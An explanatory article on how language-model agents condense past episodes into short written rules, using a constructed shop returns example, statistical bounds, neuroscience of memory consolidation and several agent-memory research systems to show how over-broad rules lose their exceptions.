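# How language-model agents turn many experiences into short rules, and what goes wrong when the rules are too broad

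## Agents, episodes and rules

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, chooses each step of a task. The program gives the model an instruction, and the model picks an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or answering a customer. The program carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the model picks the next action. Many agents also keep a written memory of past tasks and condense it into short rules for future ones. A rule is shorter than the records it is based on and may also help with new tasks, but it leaves out details, sometimes including the circumstances in which it should not apply.

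*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2027) divides an agent into the model, the reusable artifacts (memories, instructions, programs) and the harness, which is the code that assembles the model's input, calls the tools and handles retries. Written rules are artifacts, so an agent can gain or lose rules without any change to its model.

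### Why an agent needs a memory outside the model

A model can draw on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and on its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, defines the window as the text a model can refer to while writing a response, including the response itself. Window size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* estimates that a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

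An agent that opens long documents fills its context window quickly, and its accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which developers call context rot. A bigger window also doesn't help the agent remember anything in the next session, which begins with the same weights and without the earlier conversation. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares organisms used in ageing research, from yeast to monkeys. The agent reads eight reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. If it learns in its first session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, it will have to find that out again in the second unless the finding was saved and given to it.

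An agent can carry a lesson from one episode to another as text or in the model's weights. To carry it as text, the program saves a note outside the model and puts it back into the context window later. To carry it in the weights, developers train the model further on the experience, which is called fine-tuning. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare saved notes to a diary, which helps a person only when they consult it, whereas a lesson they have absorbed is available everywhere. They argue that durable learning eventually needs a change in the weights or in some other trained component.

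Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts and each task combines two of them, so there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose also that a model with fixed weights correctly handles at most a share *a* of the pairs missing from its store, however many stored examples it is given. To reach an overall accuracy of *t*, the store must then cover at least (*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of all pairs. With 20 concepts, a ceiling of 60% and a target of 90%, that comes to 143 of the 190 pairs. For a suitable trained learner, the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the combining principle is, and it can be far smaller.

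The result does not hold if the fixed model can reach the target from its context, and a good written rule in that context can help it do so. The argument therefore does not count against text rules in general. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no validation on frontier models with matched computing power, and they describe external text as the right choice for products today because people can inspect and reverse it.

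### The memory cycle

An agent with a written memory goes through the same steps again and again:

1. The agent acts until it finishes the task, fails or runs out of budget.
2. The program records the episode: what the agent saw, did and got back. Papers also use the words trajectory, rollout and trace.
3. A model consolidates. It rewrites one or more episodes, or earlier rules, into more general text. The product is a rule, a short general instruction for reuse, which papers also call a lesson, insight, strategy or skill.
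4. The program stores the rule in a rule store. It may keep the original episodes too, in an episodic store, or throw them away.
5. When a new task arrives, the program retrieves the entries that seem relevant and places them in the context window.
6. The agent acts again with those entries in view, and the new episode feeds the next round.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop with three operators. Formation turns experiences into candidate memories, evolution merges the candidates with existing memories, and retrieval builds the signal that the model receives when it chooses an action. Consolidation can happen during formation or evolution. Systems differ in how often they run each operator. For example, some retrieve memories only at the start of a task, while others do so throughout.

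The third step, consolidation, changes the content most. Luo and colleagues follow a coding agent adapting a project to a new release of a software library. The agent finds that the release has removed a function and replaces it everywhere with its apparent successor. A targeted test passes, but the full set of tests exposes a fault elsewhere, so the agent undoes the change and writes a small local fix. The record mixes incidental details, facts specific to the project, and a debugging strategy worth keeping, and consolidation has to separate them. If it kept only "replace the old function with the new one", it would preserve the change that caused the fault.

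Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), a separate group, give a more formal account in *From Storage to Experience*. They write an episode as a sequence of observations and actions, τ = ⟨(o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩. An operator extracts a set of rules *K* from a batch of similar episodes, and the total length of the rules must be far smaller than that of the episodes (|*K*| ≪ Σ|τ|). They describe these rules as universally applicable. However, the inequality limits only length and does not require *K* to keep the cases in which the usual action would have been wrong.

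Systems also differ in when they consolidate experiences. Some do it after every task, while others wait and process several tasks together. Anthropic's developer workshop *Agents that remember* (2026) presented a feature called "Dreaming" that processes past transcripts in batches. A system may add new rules beside the old ones or edit the stored text. Editing the stored text is called in-place rewriting, and it erases the earlier wording.

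### What consolidation is not

Several other processes also let an agent make use of what came before, and they are easy to confuse with consolidation into text.

| Process | Material | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within one conversation | Examples and corrections in the window | The answers that follow | While the text stays in the window |
| Compaction | One long session | A summary replaces the session's history | The rest of that session |
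| Consolidation into text | Episodes, or earlier rules | The rule store | Until an edit or deletion |
| Weight training | Training examples, which may include episodes | The model's weights | Until further training alters them |

An agent can learn within a conversation without stored memory. When a user corrects it, the correction stays in the context window, and the agent gets the point right until the session ends. Stored memory also depends on the model's ability to learn from text in its window, because that is the only way a retrieved rule or episode can influence a model with fixed weights.

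Compaction is closer to consolidation, since a model writes a summary in both. When the context window is nearly full, the application asks the model to summarise the conversation so far, and work continues from the summary. He calls this lossy by design and warns that an aggressive summary can drop a detail that turns out to matter later. But a compaction summary is meant for continuing one session, where the goal and circumstances mostly stay the same. A consolidated rule is applied to tasks nobody foresaw when the model wrote it, so its wording has to make clear where it applies. Written memory makes the rule available for those later tasks. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, a Claude model creates and edits files that persist between sessions, and reads them back on demand.

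### A returns desk

A constructed example makes the problem easier to see. No such shop exists, and the numbers are there for convenience.

A shop uses an agent to handle returns, and its episodic store holds 50 episodes. In 47 of them a customer brings back an ordinary item within 30 days and the agent approves the return. In the other 3 a customer brings back software, also within 30 days but with the package open, and the agent refuses. All 50 decisions are correct under the shop's policy. A model then consolidates the episodes into one rule:

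"Approve returns within 30 days."

All 50 episodes are requests to return something, so a procedure that groups similar episodes would probably put them together. The rule is short and matches nearly every stored episode. But an agent that relies on it will approve the next return of opened software, even though every such request in its history ended in a refusal.

### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has a condition (when it holds), an action (what to do), a reason (why the action is right in those circumstances) and its exceptions (cases that the condition should exclude). Here is how the shop's rule fares, supposing that the shop refuses opened software because a customer could have copied it:

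| Part | The shop's policy | In the stored rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The customer returns the item within 30 days | Yes |
| Action | Approve the return | Yes |
| Reason | The shop can resell an ordinary item; a customer may have copied opened software | No |
| Exceptions | Opened software: refuse | No |

The condition and the exceptions together fix the rule's scope, and they can be combined into a single applicability condition, such as "within 30 days, and not opened software". *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a format. Each proposed rule has a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier, which is a program or other external check that scores whether the agent did the task correctly. There is no separate field for the reason. The expected effect makes the rule testable, because a check can observe it, but does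 not explain the rule.

The reason for an exception is useful in cases the exceptions do not name. Suppose a customer returns a music album on disc with the seal broken. An exception for "opened software" does not clearly cover the album, but the worry about copying suggests that the agent should refuse the return, or at least ask a human colleague. The reason also helps show when an exception no longer serves a purpose, for example if the shop can cancel the software licence remotely.

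The refusal is also a norm, meaning a standard for what the agent ought to do or must not do. "Look up the order number before asking for a receipt" is only a method that happens to work. If an agent loses an exception to that method, it may waste a minute. Losing the exception for opened software is more serious, because the agent then does something the shop forbids while appearing to follow policy.

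A rule's scope can depend on more than its wording. *RaMem* (2026) proposes that when an agent retrieves a stored memory, it also recover the conditions under which that memory applies, but only if the contextual cues are reliable. The records must still contain some trace of those conditions. If the shop's records never noted that the package was open, no later step could restore the exception from them.

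### Too broad, too narrow, false

The rule "Approve returns within 30 days" is too broad. It gives the right answer for the ordinary returns it was based on, but it also covers returns that should not be approved. An opened software package returned on day ten is a boundary case, meaning that it resembles the cases the rule was made for but the rule should not apply to it. Over-abstraction means giving a rule a wider scope than its episodes support, usually by dropping a condition or an exception.

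"Approve returns of unopened kettles within 30 days" is too narrow. It is right wherever it applies, but it doesn't cover toasters. "Approve returns of opened software" is false, because approval is wrong in every case the rule covers. A too-broad rule, such as "Approve returns within 30 days", is also false if read literally as a claim about all returns, but adding "except opened software" corrects it. Narrowing the rule about opened software would not correct it, because the shop's policy doesn't allow returns of any opened software. A rule can also be both too broad and too narrow. "Approve returns of boxed goods within 30 days" wrongly includes opened software that came in a box and leaves out an unboxed coat.

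An overly broad rule is harder to notice than an overly narrow one, because the agent answers confidently and still gets good results on most days. If the rule is too narrow, the agent has to work out the toaster again, which takes effort. In an exploratory study, Tang and colleagues added free-form lessons to an agent's memory and compared its scores with and without each one. Lessons often helped on cases like the original but did harm on boundary cases, and broad, underspecified lessons did more harm than specific ones. Some of the harmful lessons contained a valid rule, and narrowing the scope could keep the benefit while reducing the harm. The researchers rated specificity on a coarse scale, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

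Consolidation can make rules too broad or too narrow. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a model can drop the conditions under which a rule applies, even when it has grouped the right episodes together. They also found that when the episodes are very similar, the resulting rules can fit them too closely.

Researchers disagree about what an agent should keep. Luo and colleagues, in the survey of memory mechanisms, favour condensing many episodes into compact rules, because raw records pile up and tie what the agent has learned to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues would keep the original episodes as evidence and consolidate only selectively, though they grant that raw histories cannot grow indefinitely. Tang and colleagues would add a rule to lasting memory only after it passes a gate, which tests whether the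 rule helps where it should apply and does no harm where it should not.

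## How many cases a rule needs, and why exceptions drop out

An agent has only a limited number of cases to learn from, whether it condenses its episodes, keeps them or tests each rule first. Its rules sometimes miss an exception, either because none of the cases included it or because the model left it out when writing the rule. The likelihood of the first problem can be calculated with simple probability. The second depends more on what developers ask the model to save or maximise.

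### Exceptions the agent has never met

If a share *p* of all cases are exceptions, an agent that sees *n* independent cases from the same source has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing no exceptions. When exceptions make up 2% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 50 cases is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The agent would need 149 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Usually nobody knows *p*, but the same formula shows which values of *p* fit a clean record. If 50 cases contain no exception, setting (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 5.8%. At any higher rate, the chance of 50 cases without an exception would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 5.8% a 95% upper bound on *p*. The true rate may be lower, but 50 cases are too few to rule out 5.8%.

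Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons estimate the upper bound as 3/*n*, a shortcut the statistician Hanley published in 1983. For 50 cases, that gives 6%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The bound falls slowly as cases accumulate, and reaching 1% takes 299 cases without an adverse event.

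### Rules chosen because they fit

The 5.8% figure is correct only if the writer chose the rule before looking at the cases. In consolidation, a model reads the cases first and then writes a rule to fit them, so finding no exceptions among those cases is weaker evidence for the rule.

If 1,000 candidate rules are each wrong in 10% of cases, any one of them has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 cases without an error (0.9⁵⁰). On average, about five of them will. A model that picks one of those five will have a rule that fits all 50 cases but is still wrong 10% of the time.

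The general bound follows in three steps:

1. A rule with an error rate above *e* fits all *n* cases with a probability of at most (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−*en*).
2. With *M* candidates, the chance that at least one such rule fits is at most *M* × exp(−*en*).
3. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives *e* = ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*.

With 1,000 candidates and 50 cases, the bound is about 20%. With one candidate it is 6%, the same figure the surgeons' shortcut gives. Lowering the bound to 6% with 1,000 candidates takes about 165 cases. Alternatively, someone could test the chosen rule on 50 new cases that the model did not see when it wrote the rule. If the rule made no errors on them, the bound would again be 5.8%.

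Nobody can count the rules that a language model might have written, but a rule's length gives a rough substitute. In a code fixed beforehand, there are at most 2ᵇ rules of *b* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A thousand candidates correspond to about 10 bits. For a rule of 100 bits, the formula gives a useless bound of more than 100% on 50 cases, and reaching 6% would take about 1,200 cases. This may be too pessimistic for a language model, which has read about many shops and starts with some idea of which policies are plausible, so in effect it chooses from a shorter list.

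The same reasoning gives the mathematical case for short rules. A textbook chapter, *Occam's Razor*, proves that, under suitable conditions, an algorithm that always finds a short rule consistent with its sample will also predict new cases well. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) requires that such an algorithm make no errors on the sample and that the complexity of its output grow more slowly than the sample does. "Approve returns within 30 days" is short enough, but it gets three of the shop's 50 cases wrong, so the theorem does not apply to it.

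### Why an agent's cases are worth less than their number

Eypasch and colleagues give their formula for independent observations, and O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, adds that the probability must stay constant. The observations an agent makes while working rarely meet either condition.

An agent's cases often come in groups. If the 50 returns came from ten customers, each sending back five items from one order, the five decisions in an order might always agree. The shop would then have only ten independent cases, and the upper bound on the exception rate would be 26%. Near-duplicate tasks also led to the rules that Zhang and colleagues found to fit their episodes too closely.

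The kinds of cases also change over time. If the shop starts selling software in November, earlier returns contain no information about opened software, however many there are.

A third difficulty is that the agent's own rules affect what it records. Once it relies on "Approve returns within 30 days", it also approves returns of opened software. Unless someone reports the mistake, the program may store the episode as another success. The count of supporting cases then rises, although the evidence for the rule is no stronger. For these reasons, the bounds above are usually optimistic.

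### When it pays to name an exception

In the returns example, the agent has seen the exception three times. We can use the minimum description length principle to decide whether a short rule should mention it. Under this principle, the best rule has the shortest total description, counting both the rule and whatever else is needed to reconstruct the data from it.

Suppose that the shop has a list of its 50 return requests, including the item and the state of the packaging, but not the decisions. "Approve returns within 30 days" reconstructs 47 decisions. To get the other three right, the description can simply list which cases they are. There are C(50, 3) = 19,600 ways to choose three cases out of 50, so picking out the right three takes log₂ 19,600, or about 14 bits. The alternative is to add a clause to the rule, "except opened software". The length of such a clause depends on the code,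 so take it to be 30 bits. Here is how the two compare if exceptions stay at 6% of cases:

| Cases | Exceptions | Listing the exceptions | Adding the clause | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 14 bits | 30 bits | The list |
| 100 | 6 | 30 bits | 30 bits | About equal |
| 500 | 30 | 160 bits | 30 bits | The clause |

(A full code would also have to give the number of exceptions. That takes another 6 to 9 bits and matters only in the middle row.)

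The list grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases, while the clause stays the same length however often the agent uses it. With 500 cases, the clause is clearly worth having. With 50, the shortest complete description is one general rule plus three individual cases, which is close to what an agent has if it keeps both a rule store and an episodic store.

Every decision can be recovered from either version, so the code is lossless. A summary doesn't have to meet that standard. When a developer asks a model for a short lesson, the model can write only "Approve returns within 30 days". This saves another 14 bits compared with the list, but only by getting three decisions wrong. Exceptions disappear when nothing requires the short version to reproduce the cases. A preference for brevity doesn't explain the loss by itself, because a lossless code can also be chosen for its brevity and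 still keeps the exceptions in some form.

### Rare exceptions with large costs

Description length counts every wrong decision alike, and so does accuracy. The rule without its exception is right in 94% of the shop's cases, which sounds respectable. But suppose that a correct approval is worth 1 point to the shop, a wrong approval costs 20, and a refusal counts as zero. The totals over the 50 cases are then:

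- with the flat rule: 47 × 1 − 3 × 20 = −13
- with the exception kept: 47 × 1 + 3 × 0 = +47
- with every return refused: 0

On these figures, the shop would do better to refuse everybody than to use a rule that is right 94% of the time. A developer who compared the rules by accuracy would see a six-percentage-point gap between the first two rules and might well accept it to get a shorter prompt.

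More generally, if a share *q* of requests are exceptions, the flat rule averages 1 − 21*q* points per request, so it is worth using only if *q* is below 1/21, or 4.8%. A shop that had seen no exceptions in 50 returns still could not be sure, at the 95% level, that *q* was that low, because the upper bound for such a record is 5.8%.

The shop may still be right to approve returns before it has more data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a 95% upper bound out of caution can backfire when the bound is then used in a decision calculation. If the shop treats its upper bound of 5.8% as the true exception rate, approving a return loses 0.22 points on average, so it should refuse. If it instead starts by treating all exception rates as equally likely, a common default, its estimate after 50 clean cases is 1 in 52, or 1.9%,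 and approving a return earns 0.60 points on average.

Winkler and colleagues don't recommend defaults of that kind either, since different ones can give conflicting advice. They would use all available information, including what people knew before the cases came in. For the returns agent, that might include knowing that many shops treat opened software differently. The agent would then have a reason to ask a colleague about its first return of opened software, even though there was no sign of a problem in its 50 episodes.

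The figure of −20 is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. If a wrong approval lost only 5 points, the flat rule would earn 47 − 15 = 32, which is still less than 47 but well above zero. To tell these situations apart, the agent needs some information about the penalties, which a count of how often each decision occurred doesn't provide.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People also form general knowledge from individual experiences. Researchers on agent memory often cite a neuroscientific theory of how the brain does this without losing what it already knows. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) propose that two parts of the brain learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly. It then reactivates that experience many times, and the neocortex, the brain's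 outer layer, changes a little each time. This would explain cases such as HM, a patient who had large parts of his hippocampal system surgically removed. He had great difficulty forming new memories and lost some from the weeks and months before surgery, but his older ones seemed intact.

McClelland and colleagues used an artificial neural network to show what would go wrong if the neocortex stored everything immediately. They trained the network on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly, until it represented similar things in similar ways. Then they taught it about the penguin, a bird that can swim but not fly.

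In one condition the network was shown the penguin over and over by itself. It learned about the penguin quickly, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, as if they could swim and could not fly. Its answers about other birds got much worse. This is the reverse of the returns desk example, where the rule crowds out its exceptions. In the other condition the penguin was mixed in with the rest of the facts. Learning took far longer, but the network eventually answered correctly about the penguin, and its other answers hardly suffered.

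Their explanation is that each experience is a single sample from a larger population. Suppose a network keeps a running estimate *w* of some quantity and adds *r*(*x* − *w*) to it after each new observation *x*. If the learning rate *r* is 1, the estimate equals the latest observation. If *r* is 0.02, the latest observation counts for 2% of the estimate, and the rest comes from earlier ones. A network with a lower learning rate averages over more cases, so its estimate for the population eventually becomes more accurate.

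Slow learning can lose exceptions. Different experiences reinforce the features they share, but an unusual detail needs more repetitions of its own. If the hippocampal trace fades before the neocortex has had enough repetitions, the detail is lost. McClelland and colleagues use this to explain why long-term memory tends to be schematic. They add that frequent reactivation can preserve even a completely arbitrary detail that a person encountered only once.

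An agent's written episodes don't fade in this way. Developers have already used replay in other AI systems. Dharshan Kumaran of DeepMind told R&D World that the company's game-playing networks stored recent episodes and replayed them in mixed order, which kept any one stretch of experience from dominating what the network learned.

The theory is about how two systems cooperate. Not all psychologists think people need the general summary. In some theories, people instead classify new things by comparing them with stored instances.

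### When consolidation should stop

McClelland and his co-authors explained why memories transfer slowly to the neocortex, but not why some seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) suggests that transferring everything would make the brain worse at prediction. McClelland, who was not involved in the study, told Nautilus that it dealt with aspects of generalisation his own group had not considered.

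Their model has three parts:

- The teacher stands for the environment. It is a simple network with fixed connections that turns 100 inputs into one output and adds random noise.
- The student stands for the neocortex. It is a network of the same size as the teacher, and it has to learn the connections from examples.
- The notebook stands for the hippocampus. It stores each example after a single exposure and later replays the examples to train the student.

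The researchers measured how badly the system reproduces past examples (memory error) and how badly it predicts new ones from the same teacher (generalisation error). The notebook could reproduce its 100 stored examples from the start, but it predicted new ones poorly because, with so many inputs, a new case is almost never close to a stored one.

The effect of replay on the student depended on how predictable the teacher was. Without noise, more replay improved both the student's memory and its predictions. With a signal four times as strong as the noise, replay helped at first, but then the student began to fit the noise in the stored examples and its predictions got worse. In very noisy environments, even a little replay could do harm. This overfitting was worst when there were about as many examples as connections to learn.

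Sun and colleagues therefore propose that consolidation should stop once more of it would worsen generalisation. The student then remembers the examples imperfectly, but the notebook still stores them. One way to find the stopping point is to set aside some of the stored examples, 10% in one of their simulations, and never train the student on them. Training stops when the student's errors on these examples start to rise.

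They illustrate the result with a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. She learns that birds fly and that fresh strawberries taste sweet. Both are likely to be true on other days, so they should become general knowledge. Her father's shirt also happened to be the same colour as the strawberries. She can remember this coincidence as part of that day, but she should not expect it to happen again.

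A detail can also look random because the learner lacks the relevant information. In the model, inputs the student cannot observe have much the same effect as noise. The shop's refusals would look random if its records left out the state of the packaging.

On this account, a detail belongs in the rule if it is predictable, even if it is rare. The shop refuses opened software every time, so that exception belongs in the rule. Sun and colleagues note that their theory favours "rare gems from a wise source" over frequent misinformation. But the agent has seen only three cases. By the same arithmetic as before, three refusals out of three are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 37% (since 0.37³ is about 0.05). Without the written policy or a reason for the refusals, the agent has grounds to keep the exception, but also to keep the three episodes in case it has misread them.

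The evidence for the theory comes from simulations and from its fit with earlier experiments on memory loss. Sun and colleagues call that fit intriguing but inconclusive, because nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable a real experience is. Janelia, the research campus where several of them worked, says the next step is to test the theory experimentally.

Applying the theory to language-model agents is a further extrapolation, because their errors can arise differently. The student goes wrong by adjusting numerical connections until they fit noise, whereas a language model can drop a condition in a single rewrite, even when the episodes contain no noise. Still, Zhang and colleagues built one of their test environments around the same division, with a buffer of original episodes and a separate store of lessons. The stopping method may also suit software better than brains. Sun and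 colleagues doubt that the brain reserves memories purely for checking and never learns from them, but a program can easily hold back some episodes, including boundary cases, and try a new rule on those first.

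## The case for compact rules

Most of an episode is useless for the next task. If each of the 50 episodes at the returns desk were 2,000 tokens long, rereading them all would take 100,000 tokens for every new customer, while "Approve returns within 30 days" takes fewer than ten. The longer text takes more compute to process, and the model may not use it well. Xu and colleagues cite work by Norman Paulsen, who found that models with a context window of 128,000 tokens used only about 20,000 of them effectively.

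The agent could instead retrieve the three or four episodes that most resemble the new request. That works well if the customer is returning another kettle. But suppose a customer wants to return a gift card after scratching off the panel over the code. No stored episode involves a gift card, and a search for similar wording might find one about a birthday present. It would be more useful to have the rule "Approve returns within 30 days, unless the customer could have kept what they paid for" in memory. That rule covers both the opened software and the gift card, although it mentions neither. A model could write it only by working out why the shop refuses software, since the reason isn't in any single episode.

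A short list of rules is also easier for people to check. A shop manager can read a page of rules and correct a rule about software, but is unlikely to read 50 transcripts.

### A ceiling on retrieval

Xu and colleagues' theorem about pairs of concepts makes the point about resemblance precise. Its proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each task combines two of *k* concepts, and all *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs are equally likely.
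- The agent has stored *n* different pairs with their correct answers, and it always gets those pairs right.
- The model's weights are fixed. On a pair missing from the store, it is right at most a share *a* of the time, whichever examples the program retrieves and however long the model reasons about them. This share is below the target accuracy *t*.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. A share *n*/*N* of all tasks is in the store, and the agent gets all of them right.
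2. The remaining share, (*N* − *n*)/*N*, is missing from the store, and the agent gets at most *a* of those right.
3. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most *n*/*N* + *a*(*N* − *n*)/*N*.
4. Requiring this to be at least *t* and solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ *N*(*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

The fraction in the last step stays the same as the field grows, but *N* rises with the square of the number of concepts. With the earlier target of 90% and ceiling of 60%, the number of stored pairs required grows from 143 for 20 concepts to 585 for 40 and 3,713 for 100.

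A standard result in learning theory gives the smaller requirement for a trained learner. It assumes that the true way of combining concepts belongs to a family of candidate functions of limited complexity, in which case the requirement does not depend on the number of concepts.

Their example uses arithmetic with remainders. The concepts are whole numbers below 101. Combining two of them means multiplying them, adding a secret constant and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. A learner that knows this procedure and sees that 7 and 12 give 95 can work out that the constant is 11, because 7 × 12 = 84. It can then combine any other pair, such as 9 and 20, which give 90. An agent that only looks up stored pairs would have to collect most of the possible pairs.

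The rule "multiply, add 11 and keep the remainder after dividing by 101" also fits on one line of text. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that can follow this line will get every pair right without training. The theorem therefore supports extracting the rule, but does not show whether to keep it as text or in the weights.

The weakest assumption is that *a* stays low. Better prompts, better examples and longer reasoning can all raise it. If *a* goes from 60% to 80%, the required store for 20 concepts falls from 143 pairs to 95, and at 90% the agent needs no stored pairs. A current model that reasons at length or writes short programs could probably find the secret constant from a few retrieved examples. If so, the theorem wouldn't apply even to the paper's own example.

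Xu and colleagues claimed to have derived a limit on *a* from information theory, but they corrected the claim in a revised paper. A model that has seen only a few examples often can't tell which of many candidate functions is right. But two candidates may disagree on only a handful of pairs, so a model that picks the wrong one can still answer nearly everything correctly. Unless the candidates differ widely, someone has to measure *a* for the specific task.

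The proof also relies on all pairs being equally common, which would be true in few workplaces. If a small number of pairs made up three-quarters of all requests, storing only those would be enough to reach the 90% target.

A rule store can have a similar limit. Suppose it contains "Refuse opened software" and "Replace faulty goods free of charge", and a customer brings back opened software on a faulty disc. Neither rule settles the matter, so the outcome depends on how well the model combines them. Xu and colleagues make the same point about Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saves short programs as skills. The skills are stored externally, but the ability to combine them comes from the model's weights.

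Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to test their argument directly. An agent would encounter concepts one at a time over many sessions, then answer questions that combine them. The researchers would compare stored episodes, written rules, weight training and a mixture of these, giving each the same examples and computing power. If a model with fixed weights consistently matched the trained one, they would consider the performance part of their argument refuted in that field.

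### ExpeL and the software exception

*ExpeL* (2023) describes an early agent that learned written rules from its own experience, without needing access to the model's weights. After the agent attempted a set of training tasks, a model compared its failed attempts with its successful ones. The model could add a rule to a list, or edit, endorse or vote to remove an existing one. The finished list was short enough to fit in the context window, so the agent had all of it available during later tasks.

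The agent did better than two standard designs that lack such a list: ReAct, in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions, and Act, which leaves out the reasoning. Rules from one set of tasks could also help with a different target task. This result bears most directly on whether abstractions transfer, although the researchers chose the target task for that purpose.

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts ExpeL to the game Minecraft. A new rule starts with a weight of two. Endorsing or editing the rule adds one, and a vote to remove it subtracts one. For each new decision, the program retrieves up to eight rules, scoring each by the number of words it shares with the task plus a small bonus for its weight.

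The returns desk shows what these operations could do to an exception. Suppose that the program deletes a rule when its weight reaches zero, and that the 47 ordinary returns come first. The model adds "Approve returns within 30 days" after the first one and endorses it after each of the other 46, which brings its weight to 48. Then come the three refusals of opened software. The model could respond in several ways:

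| Response to the three refusals | Weight of the general rule | What happens to the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the rule to add "except opened software", then endorse it twice | 51 | It becomes part of the rule |
| Add "Refuse opened software", then endorse it twice | 48 | It becomes a separate rule with a weight of 4 |
| Vote three times to remove the general rule | 45 | It is lost |
| Change nothing | 48 | It is lost |

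Adding the exception to the general rule is the best outcome, because the agent can then no longer retrieve the permission without the exception. If the exception is a separate rule, the agent has to retrieve both. A customer message such as "I bought this last week and I'd like to return it" shares words with the general rule but none with "Refuse opened software". The agent would still retrieve both rules if its memory held only a few, but it could miss the exception if there were many.

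Three votes to remove the general rule lower its weight from 48 to 45, which records that something went wrong three times but not what. In effect, the votes measure how often the rule fits, so a rare exception barely changes the weight, however much harm ignoring it does.

Even after a good edit, a model tidying the list might later remove the exception by shortening the rule to "Approve returns within 30 days" again. This would raise the rule's weight to 52, because the program adds a point whether an edit adds the exception or removes it.

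Comparing failures with successes could help the agent learn the exception better than voting does. Suppose the agent had once approved a return of opened software, heard from a colleague that this was wrong, and refused on a second try. The two attempts would differ only in the decision, so the model would have to explain why the 30-day rule failed for this request, and the open package is the obvious reason. But all 50 decisions in the shop's records are correct, so the agent has no failures to compare with its successes.

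### Routines and strategies

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) deals with agents that navigate websites. A model turns a set of their episodes into workflows, which are routines with variables in place of specific details. The program adds the workflows to a memory that already contains instructions for basic actions such as clicking and typing.

For example, an agent that has bought a blue kettle and a pair of gloves might store the routine "type {product} into the search box, open the matching result, add it to the basket". Simply replacing the product names with a placeholder makes the routine work for products the agent has never bought, which is the kind of transfer that defenders of compact rules have in mind.

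Replacing specific items with variables can also make a rule too broad. From the 47 ordinary returns, a model might write "look up {order}, check that it is less than 30 days old, approve the return of {item}". The variable {item} doesn't exclude opened software. When the routine still mentioned kettles and coats, the agent could at least see what it was based on. To keep the exception, the model would have to add a condition to the variable, such as "{item}, unless it is opened software".

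*ReasoningBank* (2025) works at a more general level. A model writes short, titled strategies from both successes and failures, and the agent consults them in later tasks. The paper reports consistently better performance and less redundant exploration.

It combines this memory with test-time scaling, which here means letting the agent make several attempts at a task. Stored strategies steer the attempts in promising directions, and the variety among the attempts shows the model what distinguishes a good one from a bad one.

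An agent could supply the failure missing from the shop's records by handling one software return several times. It would approve the return in some attempts and refuse it in others, and a model comparing the attempts would have to explain the difference. This requires a way to mark the approvals as wrong. It also requires a simulated customer, because a shop can't repeat the same return with a real one.

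### Rules as training material

Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Memory Distillation*, write rules down and then train a model until it no longer needs them. This is close to the combination that Xu and colleagues recommend. The memory has three levels:

- Experience consists of the model's attempts at a question, with the results. The program keeps up to five successes and three failures per question and rejects near-duplicates.
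- Insight consists of strategies and lessons about one question. The model writes them by comparing its successes with its failures.
- Behaviour consists of short instructions that apply to many questions. The program groups similar questions, and a model condenses the insights from each group.

One example is a chemistry question about the mass of a molecule written as a string of symbols. In one attempt, the model misread the symbols for a ring and counted too many carbon atoms. The insight was to check ring symbols carefully and include the hydrogen atoms that the notation leaves out. In the resulting behaviours, the same advice applies to any molecule written this way.

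During training, the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only a question and answers it. The teacher is also given the relevant memories, and training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. Afterwards the student answers questions without any stored text.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice science questions and on programming problems, where a solution counts only if it passes every test. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model:

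| Version | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.9% | 27.1% |
| Growing text memory, weights fixed | 54.0% | 35.9% |
| Self-training without lasting memory | 74.4% | 47.9% |
| Self-training with a memory written in advance | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| Self-training with memory discarded after each step | 75.7% | 48.1% |
| Full method | 77.2% | 51.7% |

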